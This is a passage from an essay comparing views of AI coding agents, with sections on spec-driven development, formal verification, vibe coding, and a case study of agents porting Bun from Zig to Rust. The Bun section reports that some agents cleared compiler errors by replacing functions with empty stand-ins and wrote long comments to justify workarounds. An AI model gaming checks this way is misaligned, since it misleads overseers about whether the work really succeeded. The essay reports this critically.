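2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Every answer that the library supplies halves the number. If it answers four of the questions, 64 programs remain.

To use invented figures, suppose the library has a firm preference on all ten questions but types only the one line, and the model's usual choice has an independent 90% chance of matching each preference. The chance that the page is right in every respect is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the library cares about only four of the ten, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and any of 64 programs will do. *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (Syme, 2025) makes this point in defence of short requests, comparing them to constraint programming, in which a programmer states the conditions and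 the computer finds any solution that meets them. Syme argues that much of what people call ambiguity is useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less.

Older high-level languages also let people leave things out. In *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services gives the example of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Someone who wants the names of all members with overdue books asks for them in SQL, and the database system works out how to search. The same names come back however it searches, whereas the line about the login page leaves open what the result should be.

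In ordinary programming, people answer the ten questions. The librarian answers a few when someone asks. The programmer answers others, and may accept the default settings of a ready-made login package without much thought. In *Conversation*, Joshi and Fowler (2025) discuss the many small decisions that come up only while someone is writing the code, which is why Joshi calls the first specification "at best a hypothesis". A colleague may object to some of the answers in code review. The compiler settles none of them, because by the time it runs, the code already determines whether the account gets locked.

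Given only the one-line request, the agent answers all ten questions itself, except those that the library's existing code or standing instructions settle and those it stops to ask about. Someone who tries the page will see at once whether it has a sign-up button, but may never enter a stranger's email address to check what the error message reveals. The agent is therefore doing the programmer's job as well as the compiler's, so the compiler comparison covers only part of its work.

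### Dijkstra's objection and the reply

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, thought in the late 1970s that programming in English was a bad idea even if someone could build a machine that understood it. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* observes that giving the machine more work doesn't necessarily leave the person with less, because communication is also work and a poor choice of language can add to it on both sides. A machine that accepts English must do far more, and the person may still end up with more to do.

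Dijkstra's other argument comes from the history of mathematics. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed in words and pictures, and that progress came with symbols. A pupil who has written 3x + 5 = 20 can subtract 5 from both sides without thinking about what x stands for. The rules are few, and a text that breaks them is visibly wrong. English lacks this protection, and for Dijkstra its "naturalness" is just the ease with which people can use it to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

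The most direct reply is from Brooker (2025), in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*. He points out that almost all programs have always begun as requests in ordinary language. This works because programmers use common sense and ask questions, such as whether "the daily average" means the mean or the median. With a language model, people can have that conversation with a computer. Brooker sees corrections as the way people arrive at a specification, while critics see each one as a failure to get the program right the first time. *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* adds that Dijkstra was thinking of programs such as sorting methods and operating systems, where "correct" has a clear meaning. For many business applications, people find out what counts as correct only by building and using them.

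Brooker works for the company that makes Kiro, a tool for programming in this style, but he acknowledges the style's limits. His example is Paxos, a method for getting several computers to agree on a value even if some fail. An ambiguity in the English description of Paxos causes a common bug in programs that implement it. He also accepts that it may not be obvious that the current answer is still wrong. For such cases he expects programmers to go back to formal notation.

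Much of Dijkstra's objection still holds after that concession. Brooker is right about where programs come from, but someone used to have to turn the conversation into code, and while writing it they repeatedly had to answer questions such as what to do on 31 January. An agent can settle those questions without mentioning them, which leaves the person using it no reason to continue the conversation.

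One way out is to put the answers into the English. Gabriella Gonzalez, in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), argues that a text precise enough to do this turns into code. Her example is Symphony, OpenAI's program for managing groups of agents, which OpenAI published with a specification that people could hand to their own agent. The specification contains lists of database fields, stretches of near-code and formulas such as this one for how many milliseconds to wait before trying a failed job again:

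delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

Gonzalez gave the specification to Claude Code and asked for a version in Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs, and after she had Claude fix them, the program still made no progress on a sample task of creating an empty project folder.

This was one attempt, in a less common language. Gonzalez also mentions that the specification is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own program. The formula is also quite easy to state in English: wait ten seconds after the first failure, double the wait after each later one, and never wait longer than the maximum, which is normally five minutes. But Gonzalez does establish that somebody still has to decide on the ten seconds, the doubling and the five minutes. Being that precise takes about the same effort in English as in code.

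*I still care about the code* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the model itself. It calls language models "inferrers" rather than compilers. Someone might constrain a model so tightly that it almost always gave the same output, but the input might then no longer be ordinary English.

### Keeping the specification as the source

If prompts are source code, programmers should keep and maintain them, as they do with Python files. At present, many people keep the generated code and lose the prompt. Specification-driven development is meant to fix this. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found people using the name for three practices. In the mildest, a team writes a specification before the agent starts and may throw it away afterwards. In a stricter version, the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the program changes. In the strictest,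 people edit only the specification, and a tool generates all the code from it.

Some industries already use the strictest version of this approach, in which people edit only the specification and never the generated code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes how car engineers draw control systems as diagrams in a program called Simulink, test them by simulation and generate C code from them. But Simulink's diagrams have a defined meaning, and an ordinary code generator translates them, so the generator is a compiler in the full sense.

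The gains are less certain with English. Piskala compares the request "Add photo sharing to my app" with a four-sentence specification that gives the file types, the size limits, where photos are stored and who may delete them. The specification is much better, but it omits who may see the photos. This is a surprising omission for a photo-sharing feature, and it is easy to miss because the text seems complete.

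Keeping a specification preserves decisions that can get lost when they are only typed into a chat. When Brooker had Kiro make a small Towers of Hanoi puzzle game, the button that was supposed to solve the puzzle started a new game instead. He added two lines to the requirements file and had Kiro update the code, which left the decision on record for the next change.

Böckeler tried three of these tools in September 2025 and was less impressed. Kiro turned a small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. GitHub's spec-kit produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code, and its agent treated notes about existing parts of the program as a request to build them again. Tessl aimed at the strictest version and put a do-not-edit notice at the top of the code. When Böckeler generated code several times from the same Tessl specification, the results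 differed, though making the specification more detailed helped.

For a team that regenerates its code, random variation matters after all. Each time Tessl or a similar tool rebuilds the login page, it can settle differently the questions that the specification leaves open. Library members might no longer stay logged in, although the library only asked for a larger button. A team can prevent this by keeping the old code and having the agent change it as little as possible, but then the code becomes a source alongside the specification. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* reports that agents given both gradually follow the code and fail to update the specification. It recommends specifications that describe the next change and the reasons for it, and advises against keeping a permanent prose copy of the program.

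Böckeler was also reminded of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from diagrams or specialised notations. It never caught on because it was too rigid and took too much work. Language models remove much of that work, but they also remove the formal notation that let tools check whether a specification was complete and consistent. Böckeler's tests are more than a year old, and the tools and models have changed since, but better models don't restore that checking.

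### Programs that come with a proof

Another approach is to give up English for the part that matters. A formal specification states in mathematical notation what a program must do, and a proof checker can then confirm that the program does it for every possible input. For the library, let M = 12 × year + month, which numbers the months in one long row. A formal specification of `due_date` might have two conditions:

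- M(due) = M(borrowed) + 1
- day(due) = the smaller of day(borrowed) and the number of days in that month

For a loan on 5 December 2026, the first condition gives January 2027 as the due month. For a loan on 31 January 2027, the second condition gives the smaller of 31 and 28, so the book is due on 28 February. Unlike a test, which covers one date, a proof covers every date, so no one could prove correct the version that repairs only December, because it fails on 31 January.

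Using a proof checker to verify generated code against a formal specification restores two of a compiler's guarantees. The source language has a defined meaning, and the program preserves that meaning. The third guarantee, repeatable output, hardly matters because any program that passes the proof checker meets the specification. Trail of Bits wants such tools to be available before developers stop reviewing code.

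People have built such software by hand, including CompCert and seL4, the core of an operating system, which has proofs of its correctness and security. But the work is so slow that verified software has stayed rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this more to the effort of writing the proofs than to any gap in the theory. Writing proofs suits agents well because a proof checker can determine with certainty whether each proof is valid.

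*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well ordinary language models could write code from formal specifications, along with whatever the proof checker needed to accept it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages.

| Language | Specifications | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
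| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny's checker finds much of the proof by itself, while Lean generally needs more of it written out, which probably explains part of the gap. The problems also differed between the languages. When Bursuc and colleagues added an English description to the formal specification, the results did not improve significantly, as one would expect if the specification already contained everything the model needed.

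The same study reports that success on an older set of Dafny tasks rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis by a contributor to the study, the 96% counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model solved about 89%. Those tasks were also easier, because the model received a finished program and only had to restore the missing hints for the checker.

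These figures now understate what models can do, particularly in Lean, the language in which OpenAI and Anthropic checked their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Researchers have moved on to harder tasks. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* describes giving an entire lemma, a single step in a larger proof, to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 with no special training for proofs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests models on resolving real software issues with machine-checked proofs.

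None of this helps if the specification is wrong. If someone at the library writes down only the first condition for `due_date` and forgets the second, a function that makes every book due on the first of the next month satisfies the specification, and an agent can prove that it does. A book lent on 31 January would then be due the next day. Even with both conditions, the specification would be wrong if the library had meant to give January's borrowers a few days into March. The proof would be valid, but members would get fines they don't owe. Parnas warned in 1985 that a formal specification for missile-defence software might be wrong or incomplete, and that no proof would reveal it.

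People can at least look for such mistakes without reading the notation. Brooker describes work by colleagues at Amazon who turn a policy written in English into formal logic, restate it to the customer for approval and search it for contradictions. People can also review test cases that the computer generates from the specification. A librarian who sees "lent 31 January, due 1 February" will object immediately, but one who sees only loans from the middle of the month will probably miss the mistake.

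## The case for calling them a new kind of software construction

People who call coding assistants a new kind of software construction expect that software will normally be made without any person writing the program. A person will set a goal, supply checks, and accept or reject the result. For example, a librarian who objects when a program gives a due date of 1 February has corrected the program without writing any of it.

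Suppose the librarian gives an agent ten loan dates, each with the right due date, and the agent revises its function until it gets all ten right. The list only helps the librarian tell a good program from a bad one. It isn't itself a program in any language, because it leaves out nearly every day of the year. So the librarian has neither approved code, as someone using autocomplete does, nor written a text that determines what the program does, as someone using a high-level language does.

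### Software 3.0, vibe coding and agentic engineering

Much of the vocabulary comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In February 2025 he coined "vibe coding" for a way of programming in which he accepted all of the model's changes without reading them, pasted error messages back to it and forgot the code existed. He said it suited throwaway weekend projects.

Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarises a talk he gave that June, in which he divided software into three kinds. In Software 1.0, people write code. In Software 2.0, they choose data to train a neural network, and the training produces the program. In Software 3.0, they direct a language model in plain language. The newsletter Latent Space condensed this to "Prompts are now Programs", which sounds like the higher-level language view again.

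One of Karpathy's later examples, the installer for the agent system OpenClaw, goes further. The installer for a complicated program is usually a script with separate instructions for each kind of computer. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) describes OpenClaw's installer as a block of text that the user pastes into a coding agent. The agent inspects the computer, runs commands and deals with errors as they come up. It installs the program directly, perhaps with different steps each time, whereas a compiler would turn the text into an installer that people could keep and run again.

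Karpathy also tried vibe coding a real product, MenuGen, which turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He says in *Vibe coding MenuGen* that he wrote none of the code and doesn't really know how it works. The first version appeared so fast that he felt 80% done, though it was closer to 20%. Most of his effort then went into accounts, keys and settings on other companies' websites.

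While adding payments, he noticed that Claude was matching each payment to a customer by email address. Anyone who paid with one address and logged in with another might never get what they had bought. He told Claude, which switched to permanent user IDs. A quick test using the same address for both would have passed, so a person who strictly followed the February recipe would probably have learned of the bug only when a customer complained.

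Programmers took a while to agree on a name for the more careful practice. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, proposed that phrase for the way professionals work fast with language models while staying accountable for the result, but by February 2026 he could see that "agentic engineering" was becoming the preferred term. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complained that people were using "vibe coding" for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human oversight.

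An agent may write all the code in both vibe coding and agentic engineering. A vibe coder accepts what seems to work, while someone doing agentic engineering controls the design and the tests and decides whether to accept the code. Graham Dumpleton, a veteran Python developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, had an AI write every line of his testing library wrapture and insists that it "was not vibe coding", because he knew exactly what the result needed to be.

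Even people who insist on the distinction find it hard to keep. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write for his production software. If he asks Claude Code for a routine piece of a web service, with tests and documentation, he expects the result to be right. He feels guilty about this and worries that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. He still chooses the design, but he has little other control when the agent also writes the tests.

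### Code that people can delete

Supporters of this view point to three things they think people couldn't do before. One is to treat code as disposable. Charity Majors of Honeycomb, which makes tools for software developers, writes in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026) that in 2025 lines of code went from being treasured and reused to being "disposable and regenerable, practically overnight".

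She takes the idea further with a thought experiment by the programmer Chad Fowler, in which all of a system's code is deleted. Fowler argues that if this is alarming, it is usually because nobody knows exactly what the system has to do, which failures are unacceptable, or how to tell whether a replacement is right. If the library deleted its lending program, an agent could write another in minutes, but the library would lose the rule for 31 January if that rule existed only in the old code. Fowler thinks code should be like a cache, a temporary copy that people can rebuild from something more permanent.

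Majors compares this to the change in how companies manage servers. Administrators used to repair each machine by hand until no two were alike and nobody dared replace one. Now many companies replace machines routinely. Honeycomb shuts down the oldest server in one of its main data systems every Tuesday, and trusts its recovery process because the process runs every week. Chad Fowler, in *Regenerative Software*, wants teams to treat programs the same way, regenerating code instead of maintaining it.

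Majors cautioned in June 2026 that the tools for this didn't exist yet, and that anyone who has moved a large database should be humble about their ability to write down everything users expect. Users also don't want the buttons to move slightly every day.

Cheap code also saves less money than it might seem to. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that 60–80% of a business program's lifetime cost comes after the first version. If a program costs $100,000 in all and agents make the first version free, the owner still pays $60,000 to $80,000. The rule rests on sources from 1980 to 2002, and Fowler could reply that regeneration would cut the later costs as well. That saving depends on whether the owner has recorded what the program must do, which agents can't do alone.

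### Changing the language and changing it back

A programming language used to be close to a permanent choice, because moving a large program to another one meant years of rewriting. After agents moved Bun from Zig to Rust, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), thought Bun could probably be moved to any language its makers liked within a week or two. He therefore called Rust "expendable" and thought it was a mistake to see the move as a victory for Rust.

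Willison heard something similar from an employee of a medium-sized technology company. The company had just used agents to replace its separate iPhone and Android apps with a single app written in React Native, a framework that works on both platforms. Willison asked why, since agents should also have made it cheaper to maintain two apps. The employee said that React Native now did everything they needed, and that if the decision was wrong, they could port the apps back.

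This is only one conversation, and the company hasn't ported anything back, but believing that it could has already affected its decision. A team that can undo its choice of language may just try one, instead of studying the choice for months as it would if it expected to use the language for ten years.

The choice of language is reversible when developers have a way to check the program's behavior that doesn't depend on the language. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so its developers could run them against both the old program and the new one. A company that has few tests, or whose tests work only with its present code, can still ask an agent for a translation, but it will have trouble checking whether the translation is right. Whether a company can reverse its choice therefore depends mostly on the tests people wrote before using the agent.

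### A result in place of a program

The most radical version of the view is that people often don't need a lasting program. Suppose the librarian wants to know how many of last winter's loans fell due on a day when the library was closed. An agent can write a short program, run it on the loan records, report the number and delete the code. Previously, the librarian would have counted by hand or done without the answer, since hiring a programmer for one question made no sense. Karpathy describes making entire short-lived apps this way in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*.

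Sometimes even the temporary code is unnecessary. After building MenuGen, Karpathy saw someone give Google's Gemini a photo of a menu and ask it to draw the dishes onto the picture. One request replaced the app and its logins, payments and servers. "That app shouldn't exist", he says in the AI-edited transcript that accompanies his 2026 summary.

*Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) turns this into a general theory. People write the rules of traditional software before it receives any input, whereas in agentic software a language model creates the rules as it works, using code as a temporary tool. Cao calls this a change from "AI → Software → Result" to "Agent → Result", and says the person's new job is to state the intent and audit the outcome.

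Cao's argument that the change is inevitable starts from complexity. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, and each pair either interacts or doesn't, so the number of possible patterns is

2^(n(n − 1)/2).

Five parts have ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, while ten parts have 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns. Cao argues that humans' capacity to reason about such systems is fixed while models' capacity keeps growing, so beyond some size only agents can handle them.

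The arithmetic is right, but it proves little because, as Cao acknowledges, real systems don't use all the patterns. Programmers divide programs into mostly independent parts, which is how teams have built systems far too large for any one member to understand. The paper contains no new experiments.

The idea works for questions somebody asks once, but it works badly for `due_date`, which runs at every loan. If an agent decided each due date afresh, two members who borrowed books on 31 January might get different dates, and the one with the earlier date could reasonably complain. An ordinary program applies the same rule to both and costs almost nothing to run. Majors makes the same point about payments, which have to go through every time.

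The results of throwaway code are also harder to check. If the agent reports that 37 loans fell due on closed days, the librarian can count the loans for a few weeks by hand. But if the agent deleted its code and kept no record, nobody can find out whether it treated Christmas Eve as a closed day.

### What professionals delegated in 2025

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied how experienced developers used agents between August and October 2025. They watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience work on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, and interviewed them afterwards. They also emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and analysed 99 usable replies from respondents who averaged almost 13 years of professional experience.

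All 13 developers kept some control of the work. The 11 who were building something new also directed its design, while the other two were only fixing bugs. Nine developers, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median was 1.8 steps per request.

Huang and colleagues counted how many survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for different tasks. For small or simple tasks, 33 called agents suitable and 1 called them unsuitable. For following a well-defined plan, the counts were 28 and 2. More respondents called agents unsuitable than suitable for business logic and other tasks that need specialist knowledge (15 to 2), and for producing code that needs no checking or changes (23 to 5). Twelve said that agents couldn't replace human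 decisions, and none said that they could.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Three of the 13 were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched what the agent did, tried out the program and refused some of the agent's choices, such as installing extra packages. This gave them some control, but they were closer to the librarian with ten dates than to a programmer who reads each change. One survey respondent also thought prototypes of about 2,000 lines could be vibe coded efficiently.

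The respondents came from AI projects, so they were probably keener on agents than most developers, which makes their caution more telling. The study's timing matters more, because it ended just before agents improved sharply. In October 2025 Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small system for training a chatbot, almost entirely by hand, and Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It* quotes him as finding agents "net unhelpful". By January he was coding mostly in English, and The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he thought agents had crossed a threshold in December.

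The study is therefore good evidence that professionals still directed how their programs were built in late 2025, but weak evidence about late 2026. Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll suggests that many still wanted to make the final decision, though it doesn't show whether they read what they approved.

### Whether managers already worked this way

One objection is that none of this is new. Managers have always set goals and accepted work they didn't do themselves. A library that hires a contractor gets a program nobody on its staff wrote, and engineers who use Simulink let a generator write the C code. The programmer Ronacher (2025) likewise describes his work with Claude Code as "being an engineering lead to a virtual programmer intern". In *The Factory Model*, Osmani (2026) argues that coding has changed dramatically but software engineering, at its core, has not.

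Willison once managed engineers at larger organisations. If another team gave his team a service for resizing images, he read its documentation, resized some images and started using it. He looked at the code only if something went wrong. He now treats agents in much the same way.

Speed and cost are part of the reply to this objection. No manager would hire a contractor to answer one question about last winter's loans, or have a team rewrite an app knowing they might later rewrite it back. Willison also observes that companies designed their whole development process around programmers who produce a few hundred lines a day. They approve designs carefully because three months spent building the wrong thing is a disaster. If building takes an afternoon, they can try a design that may be wrong. These are differences of degree, but large enough to change what people bother to build.

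The other part of the reply is that the code has no human author, whereas Simulink's C code at least comes from a diagram that an engineer drew. Willison could trust the image team because its members cared about their reputations and had to answer for their work. Claude Code, as he says, has no professional reputation. Anthropic has one, but it doesn't know what the library wanted and won't explain to the library why a book was due on a particular day.

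People also used to take signs of effort as evidence of care. If a project had a hundred recorded changes, clear documentation and thorough tests, its author had probably been conscientious. Willison can now produce a project like that in half an hour, and he says he can't tell it from a carefully made one by looking, even when the projects are his own. He would rather trust a program that somebody has used every day for two weeks.

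Some firms respond by checking more. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, thinks production code should meet a higher standard if Claude wrote it than if a person did. He lists automated tests, security reviews and daily runs of tools that try to break the program with unexpected input. A manager with a trusted team would be unlikely to demand all that for a small change. So the objection is right that delegation is old, but managers have relied on the people they delegated to, and with AI-written code they need something else to rely on, such as these checks.

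### Predictions that separate the three views

The three descriptions lead to different expectations about what programmers will do as agents improve.

| | Advanced autocomplete | Higher-level language | New kind of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people keep | The code | The specification | The checks |
| What they examine before accepting a change | The code | The specification | Test results and the program in use |
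| What they do about a fault | Correct the code | Correct the specification | Add a check and have an agent try again |
| What limits the amount of software | How fast people can read code | How fast they can write specifications | How fast they can check results |

Most of the developers Huang and colleagues watched fit the autocomplete column, even though their agents did far more than complete lines. In 2026, Willison's work has moved towards the last column, since he accepts some production code based on its tests and his past experience with the agent. Both ways of working could change again. If unread code caused enough trouble, programmers would go back to reading it, as the autocomplete view predicts.

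The language view and the construction view are harder to tell apart, because in both people stop reading code. They differ most clearly in what a team needs to keep. On the language view, English is the source, so a team that has lost its code and tests can rebuild the program from the specification. On the construction view, a team can work from a short, vague request if it keeps good checks. One could test this by giving some teams a detailed specification and others a short request with a thorough test suite, deleting their programs, having them rebuild, and comparing how much real users complain about the replacements.

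An index of American software companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Klotz attributes the fall to investors' fear that companies will build software they used to rent, now that building it is cheaper. He expects companies to build more of their simple tools and of the programs that set them apart from competitors, but to keep buying systems that regulators inspect or that the business can't run without. When companies buy those systems, they are paying partly for a supplier that has kept the same system working for other customers.

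## Large programs that agents have written

In 2026, agents produced several programs of 100,000 lines or more. The best-known were ports or copies of existing software, so the agents could check their work against an older version, an established test suite, or both. There is much less evidence about large programs with no predecessor.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. It gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun from Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail, though Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model.

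Bun moved from Zig to Rust because of memory bugs. JavaScript frees memory automatically, but in Zig the programmer has to write the clean-up wherever it is needed. Bun mixes the two, and its programmers sometimes forgot a clean-up, which wastes memory, or did one twice, which can crash the program. Rust does most of this clean-up automatically, and its compiler rejects code that would use memory after freeing it, unless the programmer marks that code `unsafe`. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other fixes or features, and says the team would never have done it.

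He began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide, which was 600 lines long according to Gergely in *The Pulse*. One rule banned Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun does that work itself. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last.

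The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it for departures from the original or the guide, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents did not see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In a later review, an agent found that code which compiled still had the kind of memory bug that the move to Rust was meant to end. The code passed memory to a library that would free it a moment later, but Rust's automatic clean-up freed the same memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again.

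The first attempt at all 1,448 files went wrong within about two minutes, because agents sharing a folder ran commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands, made four copies of the project and put 16 agents on each, so about 64 worked at once. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines of code a minute, but the code did not work yet.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which is reward hacking. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the agents had stopped doing both.

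After that the agents got Bun to start, then to run single tests, and then worked through the whole test suite. In the two days after the suite's first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, with two kinds of processor for each. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change.

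Agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days, and the merged change added just over a million lines. The test suite makes 1,386,826 checks on Linux, and the agents deleted or skipped none of its tests. At Anthropic's list prices, the model cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Willison (2026) says the agents could do much of the port automatically because the tests worked for either version of Bun.

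When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work, instead of fixing the code by hand. That fits the view of coding agents as a new way of building software. But he didn't have to tell them what Bun should do, because half a million lines of existing code determined it.

### A line that looks the same in both languages

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One affected the part of Bun that updates a web page while a developer is editing it. Here is the line in simplified form:

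```text
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The line calls `insert_stale`, which adds a file to the record that Bun uses for these updates and returns the file's position in it. An assertion in the same line then checks that the position is the expected one. Developers normally make a debug build with extra checks for their own use and a faster release build for everyone else.

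In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function. The program runs the code inside the brackets before calling the function, so it adds the file in either build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands or removes before the program runs. In a release build the compiler removes the whole line, including the call to `insert_stale`.

| | Debug build | Release build |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | Adds the file | Adds the file |
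| Rust | Adds the file | Does nothing |

So the Rust version worked for a developer running a debug build. In the copies that users had, Bun never added the file, and updates failed in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. A safe translation would have put the insertion on its own line and left only the comparison inside the assertion.

The agents wrote a line that looked like the original but lost part of its meaning, which a compiler isn't allowed to do. A reviewer comparing the two files might still have missed the error, because the lines appeared to match.

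Another regression came from a number that an agent had filled in temporarily. Bun keeps a list of long file names, with room for 8,192 and then up to 4,095 overflow blocks. In Zig each block held 2,048 names. The Rust code had 64 as a stand-in, with a comment promising the real value later. The most names Bun could hold therefore fell from

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

to

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

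Some real projects have more files than that, and Bun crashed on them. A test would have revealed the mistake only if it used a project that large.

### Whether the tests can vouch for unread code

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He admits that the technology managed a port he hadn't believed it could. But he objects to using the test suite to justify merging a million lines that nobody had fully read. The Zig version had the same test suite and still had the long list of bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. Kelley asks why tests that missed those bugs would catch the ones in the new code.

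The objection is stronger because the agents kept changing the code until the tests passed, so any remaining faults were ones the tests could not detect.

The tests only had to show that the new version of Bun behaved like the old one, which people already relied on. That is easier than showing that Bun was free of bugs, but the tests can only compare the two versions on the behavior they cover.

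The number of mistakes that survive testing also depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose the tests catch 99% of mistakes (the figures here are invented). If the agents' draft has 10,000 mistakes, 100 survive, but if careful work before testing has reduced them to 1,000, only 10 do. So the better reply to Kelley is that the code had other checks besides the tests. Two agents compared each new file with the original, and Sumner compared much of the code himself. The Rust compiler also checks every line for many of the memory faults that the tests used to miss, whether or not a test runs that line.

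The Rust compiler can't fully check memory safety in `unsafe` code, which in July made up about 27,000 of the roughly 780,000 lines in Bun's Rust rewrite. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite hasn't delivered the promised safety. That seems too harsh, because 78% of the blocks are a single line, usually one that deals with the C and C++ libraries Bun depends on. After the merge, the team also ran 11 rounds of automated security review and fed unusual input to Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 repairs.

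Kelley is right that the test suite alone was not enough. The objection applies best to faults like the `debug_assert!` one, which the compiler accepts and a reader easily overlooks. Ordinary Rust code now has a check for memory faults that the Zig version didn't have.

Kelley also questions how much of the improvement came from changing languages. Some of the reduction in Bun's size came from separate engineering work, and the optimisation behind its extra speed was available in Zig too. He thinks the main way to get rid of bugs is to spend time finding them. Sumner says 128 bugs in the last Zig version were gone from the new one by July, but the team had kept working for almost two months after the merge. He doesn't separate the bugs fixed by the move to Rust from those that people and agents fixed afterwards, so subtracting 19 regressions from 128 fixes doesn't measure the port's effect.

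### How the Rust version has fared

Claude Code had switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and by Sumner's account barely anyone noticed. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026). An outside company, Prisma, tested the new version against two faults it had met on its hosting service. The first was a memory leak. On the last Zig version, a script that reproduced the leak passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds. On the Rust version, it ran for 4,096 rounds and peaked at about 118 MiB. The second fault was that a group of database connections froze when a paused machine resumed. On the Rust version, the connections recovered.

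Everyone else waited for a stable release, which Sumner had promised for 7 July and which came out on 20 August. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the $165,000 didn't include the servers that ran the tests or any work after the merge. Lockwood guesses that if the project had kept costing $10,000 a day, the total was nearing $800,000 by late July. The daily figure is invented, but it is fair to count the later work, because Sumner wasn't yet confident enough to release what he had merged.

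Agents also submitted changes faster than the project could deal with them. Between 9 and 27 July, open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475. By mid-August Piirainen counted over 5,000 open pull requests in the whole project.

The release seems to have gone reasonably well. Bun (2026) reports that a server built with the Express framework peaks at 92 MB of memory, down from 169 MB, and that a small program starts on Linux in 5.1 milliseconds instead of 10.9. Part of the memory saving came from changes to the software that allocates memory, which have little to do with Rust. The announcement also lists more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that count starts from version 1.3.0, long before the port.

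The next version, 1.4.1, followed in early September with 202 more fixes. A day later, Bun released 1.4.2 to fix two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. One stopped programs that used the Elysia web framework from loading and could make other programs compute wrong results. New releases of large programs often have such faults. Apart from Prisma's, these figures come from Bun itself, and they cover only the first weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether the code will be easy to maintain for years.

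### Other ports and copies

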